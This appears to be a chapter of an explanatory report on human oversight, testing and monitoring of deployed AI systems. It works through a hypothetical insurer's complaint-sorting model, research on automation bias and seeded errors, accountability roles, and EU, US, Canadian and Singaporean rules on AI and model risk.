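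Checking finished work seems to be harder. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a planted fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 planted faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners (57% against 17%), but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

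Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one faultless task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that seeing a bad draft will not keep a handler alert for long.

Evidence from daily work is thinner, and it suggests that people can defer too much to algorithms in some settings and too little in others. Green cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Judges in several parts of the US often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

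### When a second opinion helps

A person adds most when they make different mistakes from the model. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, which found that mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models because their errors partly cancelled out.

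The way the insurer combines the two judgements matters as much. In its test, the clerks had found 240 of the 300 urgent letters and the system found 285, and 235 of these were found by both. If a letter is read the same day whenever either picks it out, the insurer catches 290, or 97%. If a clerk can dismiss the system's flags at a glance, the insurer catches only the 235 that both picked out, or 78%, which is fewer than the clerks found alone. These figures assume that clerks would judge the letters as they did without the system, which automation bias makes doubtful. Even so, the insurer should let a clerk add letters to the urgent pile, but let only someone who has read the whole letter remove one.

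### Two criticisms of human oversight

Green read 41 policies on government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they all share two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies require. And because the policies assume that they can, requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using any algorithm they trust only on the condition that somebody regularly overrules it.

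Green's main legal example is *Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016). The state's supreme court allowed judges at sentencing to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It relied on judges' discretion to correct the score's errors, and required that the score come with a written list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it doesn't change sentences, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than judges' discretion, which they have often used badly. The ruling left responsibility with the judge, and the tool stayed in use.

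The insurer could make the same mistake. Suppose 5% of drafted replies contain an error. A manager who would never send such drafts automatically may approve their use because "a handler checks everything", without asking how many of the errors handlers find.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when a complex automated system causes harm, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

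Elish's best-documented case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been "a minor incident". But managers had known for weeks about the clogged filter that started the chain of events and had chosen to keep the reactor running. They had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that the focus on them obscured the role of the people who had designed the control room and skimped on maintenance.

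Her more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. When Elish wrote, the driver was the one who might face charges of vehicular manslaughter.

A complaint handler who has to approve 200 drafts in a morning is in a similar position. If the handler approves a draft that promises a payment the policy excludes, the record will include the handler's name but not the name of whoever set the workload.

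### The reply: oversight can be designed and measured

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They write that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose designing, staffing and evaluating oversight like any other safety measure, and judging it by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

Gaube and colleagues also define oversight more broadly than Green, who means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. They call this the real-time layer and add two others. The systemic layer involves reviewing results over days or weeks and can include changing the system itself, while the compliance layer involves enforcing rules and contracts. Much of the evidence that people miss errors concerns the real-time layer, so it applies less to an analyst who audits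 50 unflagged letters a week.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Green wants public agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing who watches what and who can intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis and found gaps in the plans, but did not measure whether the template prevented any harm. Under either approach, the insurer needs evidence about its own reviewers.

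### What a real review needs

Reviewers need time to find errors. In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, so the gap doesn't prove that longer checks find more, but a very short check can't find much. Reviewing 10,000 drafts a month takes 500 hours at three minutes each and 83 hours at 30 seconds each. A manager who provides only 83 hours has in effect decided that nobody will compare the drafts with the policies.

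The reviewer also needs the right information, which for a drafted reply means the letter, the policy and the customer's record on the same screen. A better display may not improve accuracy, however. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who saw an AI agent's assumptions alongside the task's requirements found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Evidence on AI explanations is also mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations.

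Specific warnings look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The insurer could have other models rate each draft in the same way. However, those models may find planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

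Forming a view before seeing the AI's output should make reviewers less likely to defer to it. The physicians in the skin study worked in this order, but no comparison group saw the AI's answer first, so the study can't show how much the order helped. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which AI gave doctors either a first or a second opinion, and both arrangements beat conventional resources. The benefit of a fixed order is therefore plausible but unproven, though the idea is easy to try. Before opening a draft, a handler could note in one line what the customer is owed. The same-day team could receive a few unflagged letters mixed in with the flagged ones, without the scores, so that nobody can assume the system has already marked a letter urgent.

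Finally, the reviewer must be able to overrule the system without being penalized. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting outputs quickly. If the insurer counts drafts sent per hour, a handler who discards a bad draft and writes a new reply falls behind. The authority to overrule isn't enough on its own, as the judges' record shows, so somebody should also check whether a sample of the overrides were right.

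### Seeded errors

The number of corrections handlers make doesn't show what share of errors they catch. If they correct 350 drafts in a month, there may have been 350 faulty drafts or 1,000. The insurer can estimate the share by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the handlers catch.

For years, airport X-ray machines have inserted images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags, recorded whether the screener reacts, and given immediate feedback. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the planted images were also more likely to catch real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through. The planted images may also improve detection, because people are worse at finding things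 they rarely see.

A score for one person needs many planted cases. Its reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, if the images weren't too easy. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images and 0.9 about 390. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

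Suppose the insurer has 20 handlers who each check 500 drafts a month, and it plants an error in 2% of them. Each handler sees ten planted errors a month and would need ten months to reach 100, so the insurer shouldn't rank staff by their monthly results. The team as a whole sees 200, which is enough to estimate its catch rate. If handlers catch 140, the rate is 70%, with a confidence interval from 63% to 76%. If 500 of the month's real drafts contain an error and these are equally hard to spot, about 150 faulty replies reach customers.

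The planted errors have to resemble real ones, such as a wrong excess or a promise of cover that was in last year's policy but not this year's, because obvious errors would overstate how well handlers catch real ones. Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, as the airport screeners did, and the software must hold back every planted draft even if a handler approves it. The insurer can also test for omission errors by putting copies of old urgent letters in the ordinary queue and checking whether the clerks pull them out.

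The airport screeners were searching images, not reading text that a model had written, so their numbers may not apply to the insurer's reviewers. The insurer can still use the method to measure its own reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming one.

### Four roles

To keep blame from settling on whoever is nearest, the insurer should decide before anything goes wrong who answers for what.

| Role | Person at the insurer | Answers for |
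|---|---|---|
| Sets the threshold | Head of complaints | Urgent letters that wait because they score below it |
| Decides the single case | The handler who reads the letter or sends the reply | That judgement, given enough time and the right documents |
| Watches the monitoring | A quality analyst outside the complaints team | Following up audits and alarms, and reporting the results |
| Can stop the system | The operations director, or a named deputy | Returning the post to the clerks in time |

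Suppose the polite widow's letter scores 0.30 and waits two weeks. No handler made a mistake, because the score was below the 0.35 threshold and no handler saw the letter. The head of complaints had accepted that this threshold would miss about 25 urgent letters a month. If audits had already suggested that it was missing 100 a month and the analyst hadn't looked at the audits, the analyst has to explain why. If the analyst had reported the problem and the system kept running, the operations director has to explain why. A handler is responsible only if the letter was flagged and the handler had time to read it but put it back in the queue.

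One person can hold more than one role in a small organisation, but each role needs a single named holder. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, they found two official overseers, each of whom could easily have left the job to the other. Making the head of complaints the only person who can stop the system is also risky, because the complaints department's budget benefits from keeping it on.

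The power to stop the system is of little use if nobody can do the work without it. Green notes that people's skills deteriorate when a machine takes over part of their job. The clerks should therefore sort the post by hand for a day every few months, which would also show how long it takes to switch to manual sorting.

The provider holds none of the four roles. It may owe the insurer compensation under their contract, but the customer deals with the insurer. According to a summary by the European actuaries' association (AAE, 2025), the European insurance supervisor's opinion on AI leaves insurers responsible for systems they buy from others.

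### Effective challenge

The people in these roles can all share a blind spot, particularly if they worked on the project together. Bank supervisors therefore ask for effective challenge, which means critical review by people who are independent and powerful enough to force a change. Under the 2011 US guidance on models, effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 revision still emphasises effective challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

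At the insurer, the challenger might be a risk manager who did not help build the system and whose bonus does not depend on the hours it saves. This person has to understand the test well enough to ask why it contained only 30 urgent Spanish letters, or why the planted errors were so easy to spot. Influence is the hardest condition to meet. If the head of complaints can note an objection and carry on, the risk manager can only advise. The insurer could instead require the project team to resolve every serious objection before the system goes live, unless the board itself sets the objection aside in writing.

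Suppose the team proposes to cut the checking time for drafted replies from three minutes to one, because handlers now correct fewer drafts. The risk manager asks for the seeded-error results and finds that the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 45%. Handlers may therefore be correcting fewer drafts because they miss more errors, and the drafts may be no better than before. An effective challenger can keep the three-minute check in place until the team has audited a fresh sample of drafts.

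## What do regulators ask for, and what do organisations do?

So far, the insurer has tested, audited and documented its system to find out whether it works. The law would require only part of this, and how much depends mainly on what the system decides. Most AI rules apply to uses that affect people's health, rights or access to services, and they divide the duties between the deployer and the provider.

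### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classes certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

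Article 72 requires more of the provider, who must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data, partly from deployers, on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, so the duty is weak if those instructions are vague. It does not require deployers to measure the error rate on their own cases. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them.

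Sorting complaints is not on the high-risk list, so the insurer would probably have none of these duties. If it built a life-insurance pricing system on the same hosted model, it would have more duties than a deployer, because Article 25 treats a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use as the provider. The insurer would then have to carry out the monitoring required by Article 72 for a model it cannot inspect.

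These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

### US federal agencies

The rules for US federal agencies are already in force and are more specific about testing. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, including decisions about access to insurance, credit and government services. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses, and must stop any use that does not comply.

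An agency has to test a high-impact system before using it, even without access to the code, model or data. OMB suggests that the agency either send its own queries to the service and observe the outputs, as the insurer does, or give test cases to the vendor and ask for the results. The second method saves work but reveals the test to the company being assessed. In the same memorandum, OMB encourages agencies to make sure that vendors don't train their systems on the test data.

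The agency must also write an impact assessment and have someone who did not help develop the system review it. A named official then signs to accept the risk. After launch, monitoring must be able to detect changes to the system, its data and the way people use it. OMB defines a significant modification as an update that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. A provider's new snapshot could easily meet that definition, since it can change the error rates the agency measured.

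These requirements are close to what the insurer does voluntarily, but agencies have several ways around them. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security's new directive goes further by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that such waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. However, the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should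 still apply to testing and monitoring.

The definition of high-impact matters more than the waivers, because a use that isn't high-impact doesn't need a waiver. OMB presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants usually isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports the office's reasoning that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, that review justifies the decision and the AI's output is no longer its principal basis. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, replies that a summary or recommendation can strongly affect who gets a job even if a person makes the decision.

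The experiments on human reviewers support Anex-Ries, because they show that people often adopt an AI system's errors even when they are free to reject them. The personnel office's argument is even weaker for systems that sort. If a federal office used the insurer's system, an official would review each flagged letter, but the others would wait two weeks because of their score alone, with nobody reviewing them first. Similarly, the ranking alone determines the outcome for job applications ranked so low that no official opens them.

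Independent review also takes staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration places most duties on device makers. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, while hospitals must report only deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. These reports reveal little about a gradual loss of accuracy, because a missed diagnosis rarely looks like a device fault.

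In draft guidance of January 2025, the agency encouraged makers of AI-enabled devices to plan how to monitor performance after release. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure that performance in practice and detect drift. Neither document requires hospitals to test devices on their own patients, although the researchers who studied the updated sepsis model advise every hospital to do so.

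### Banks and the exclusion of generative AI

The three parts of validation come from guidance that US bank supervisors issued in 2011. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

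SR 26-2 still expects banks to validate the models they buy. Its principles apply even when a vendor withholds the code, data or method. A bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes to check that it is accurate and still fit for purpose. The guidance no longer calls for a yearly review, and how often a bank reviews a model now depends on the model's purpose and how often it changes. If the need is urgent, a bank may use a model before validating it, provided it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers extra controls, such as restricting its use.

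The guidance is not enforceable. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states that non-compliance alone "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks may also treat the guidance as more binding than it looks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, reports that the US Government Accountability Office concluded the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label.

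A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide for themselves how to control these systems. If a bank sorts its complaint letters with a conventional statistical model and then switches to a hosted general-purpose model, the guidance stops applying, even though the new model is harder to inspect and the provider can change it.

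OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December.

### For and against the exclusion

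The main argument for the exclusion is that the technology is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the regulators this way, though he adds that banks must still face the risks. A second argument is that the 2011 guidance didn't fit. American Banker's article points out that supervisors wrote it for conventional statistical models, and that applying it rigidly to language models created uncertainty and slowed careful projects. The American Bankers Association welcomed the change.

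The same article criticises the agencies for putting nothing in the framework's place. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who challenges the results, but the bank can no longer look up what a good answer would be. AI agents make this lack of guidance more serious, because one agent's output can become the next one's input and carry an error through the process. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general are also unhappy with the federal position and want Congress to move in the opposite direction.

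Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that examiners can use their existing tools without new rules. Events partly support this view. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. In September the umbrella group of state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. Pape (2026) describes these materials in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

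The argument about fit is convincing only for design review, which is largely impossible for a hosted model. Outcomes analysis and monitoring are still possible, and they matter more when a model changes quickly. The agencies could have kept those two parts for generative AI and dropped the design review.

### What the OCC now tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The framework covers sixteen areas, including permitted uses, human control, vendors, monitoring and testing. OCC (2026) calls all AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and states that AI helped prepare the document.

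Its main principle is that controls should depend on how much harm a failure could do, not on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. Under this principle, a complaint-sorting system would get the same scrutiny whichever kind of model it used, which corrects the oddity in SR 26-2.

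Much of the detail resembles the insurer's record. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may write down before launch and after any material change, including what the system is and isn't for, which data it may use, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The insurer makes the same distinction by reporting letters about a risk to life separately. For more consequential uses, a bank may also test how it would stop the system and carry on without it.

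The framework sets no expectations for banks, so it uses "may" and "could" throughout. It describes what an examiner might ask, but doesn't specify how many cases to test or what error rate is too high. It binds only the OCC's examiners, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

Canada's financial supervisor covers AI in its general guideline on model risk, E-23. It published the revised guideline in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative AI. Singapore's central bank proposed more detailed guidelines in November 2025, which would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would have to keep an inventory of their AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and test and monitor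 it in proportion.

Both approaches show that a regulator can cover a fast-changing technology without prescribing a method. E-23 calls for firms to rate each model's risk and match their checks to the rating, which makes sense whichever models providers offer in 2027. Canada's rules are not yet in force, so it is unknown whether such rules produce better-tested systems than the American approach.

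### What practitioners say about monitoring

Organisations can comply with monitoring rules only if they know how to monitor. The NIST report on deployed AI, by Rao and colleagues, suggests that many do not. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It asked them about gaps, barriers and open questions in monitoring. Two reviewers then sorted the answers, along with excerpts from the 87 papers, into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column gives an equivalent for the insurer.

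| Category | Question | What the insurer could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Urgent letters missed, from the weekly audit |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Requests that fail or time out |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Share of planted errors that handlers catch |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Letters with hidden instructions to the model |
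| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Letters answered after a legal deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of customers wait longer |

There was relatively more discussion of human factors in the workshops than in the papers, and less of security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that research has neglected human factors.

A lack of good reference answers is one of the main obstacles to checking whether a system still works. Participants lacked good sets of them, and one paper in the review describes such answers, or labels, as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

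Participants also lacked baselines and thresholds. One asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and others wanted to know how large a deviation should trigger a review. Some had no plan for what to do when they found an anomaly. The insurer avoided these problems by testing before launch and writing down which audit results would end the approval. An organisation that starts monitoring a year after launch doesn't know how the system performed at the start, so it can't measure how far performance has moved since then.

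Participants repeatedly mentioned cost. One saw only two ways forward, cheaper monitoring or companies willing to pay more for it. Human checks and long agent tasks add to the cost. Organisations also struggle to hire experts, and those without them may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. Vendors release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Asking users for feedback is cheaper, but participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to answer, so the results would be as skewed as the insurer's repeat complaints.

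The report records what people who chose to attend the workshops said, not how many organisations have each problem. Participants also suggested some of the papers, so the workshops and the literature are not independent evidence. The workshops took place in spring 2025, before agents became common. But the practical complaints are consistent with the rest of the evidence, including the finding that researchers have rarely tried monitoring methods in live use.

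### What organisations do

The best figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, analysed in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Among those using models, 61% had checked accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias. About four in ten therefore relied on somebody else's evidence of accuracy, as the buyers of the first sepsis model did.

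Hospitals were more likely to run local checks if they had higher operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. This suggests that money and expertise matter as well as awareness. The survey relied on hospitals' descriptions of their own practice, and a hospital that tested a model once on 200 patients could give the same answer as one that tests every month. It also mainly covered conventional predictive models rather than general-purpose ones, and practice may have changed since 2023.

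Financial firms have similar difficulties with models they did not build. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of 118 firms used AI, and third parties supplied a third of the uses. Only 34% of firms said they fully understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partly, largely because of models from other companies. The insurer's situation is therefore common. However, the survey doesn't show how many firms had validated their systems, because a firm can do that by checking outputs without understanding the model.

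Companies that run agents seem to be further behind. American Banker's article cites a 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% said they had a mature way of governing them. Deloitte sells advice on governance, so it has an interest in showing a gap. But people rarely understate their own maturity in surveys, so the true share may well be below 21%.

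None of these surveys measured how well organisations' monitoring works. A more useful survey would collect the date of each organisation's last test, the number of cases in it, and the last time a result led the organisation to change or stop a system.

### Cost and benefit

Published costs are scarce and hard to compare. The hours reported in Singapore's pilot were for single tests, not continuous monitoring. Automated checks for a changed model are cheap, so staff time is the main expense. An organisation can estimate that time from its own plans. The table shows this estimate for the insurer, assuming one minute to judge a letter, three minutes to check a draft, and two model changes a year.

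| Task | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Auditing 50 unflagged letters a week | 43 |
| Auditing 50 drafted replies a week | 130 |
| Two new tests of urgency scoring, each with two readers and 6,000 letters | 400 |
| Total | 573 |

Model changes account for 70% of the work, so choosing a provider that keeps its snapshots available for longer would save more work than cutting the weekly audits. The total is also small compared with the 6,000 hours a year that staff spend checking every draft. Testing takes proportionally more work for a company with 50 systems that each handle a few hundred cases a month, because a test needs as many cases in a small organisation as in a large one. Small organisations therefore have a reason to share test cases, or to use lighter checks on low-stakes systems, as most of the rules allow.

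The benefit is harder to estimate. Suppose a model change raises the number of missed urgent letters from 25 to 100 a month, and the audit leads the insurer to fix this three months earlier than complaints would have. About 225 fewer urgent letters would then sit in the queue, which would easily justify an audit that takes 43 hours a year. But the benefit depends on how often such faults occur and how long they would last without the audit, and hardly anybody has measured either.

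There is almost no direct evidence that monitoring improves outcomes. Hospitals and companies have found faults by testing on their own cases, but published cases over-represent successes because organisations rarely report years of audits that found nothing, or alarms that led a team to replace a working system. A fair comparison would need similar sites with and without monitoring. For example, an insurer with twenty regional offices could start audits in ten randomly chosen offices a year before the other ten, and compare how long urgent letters wait in each group during that year.
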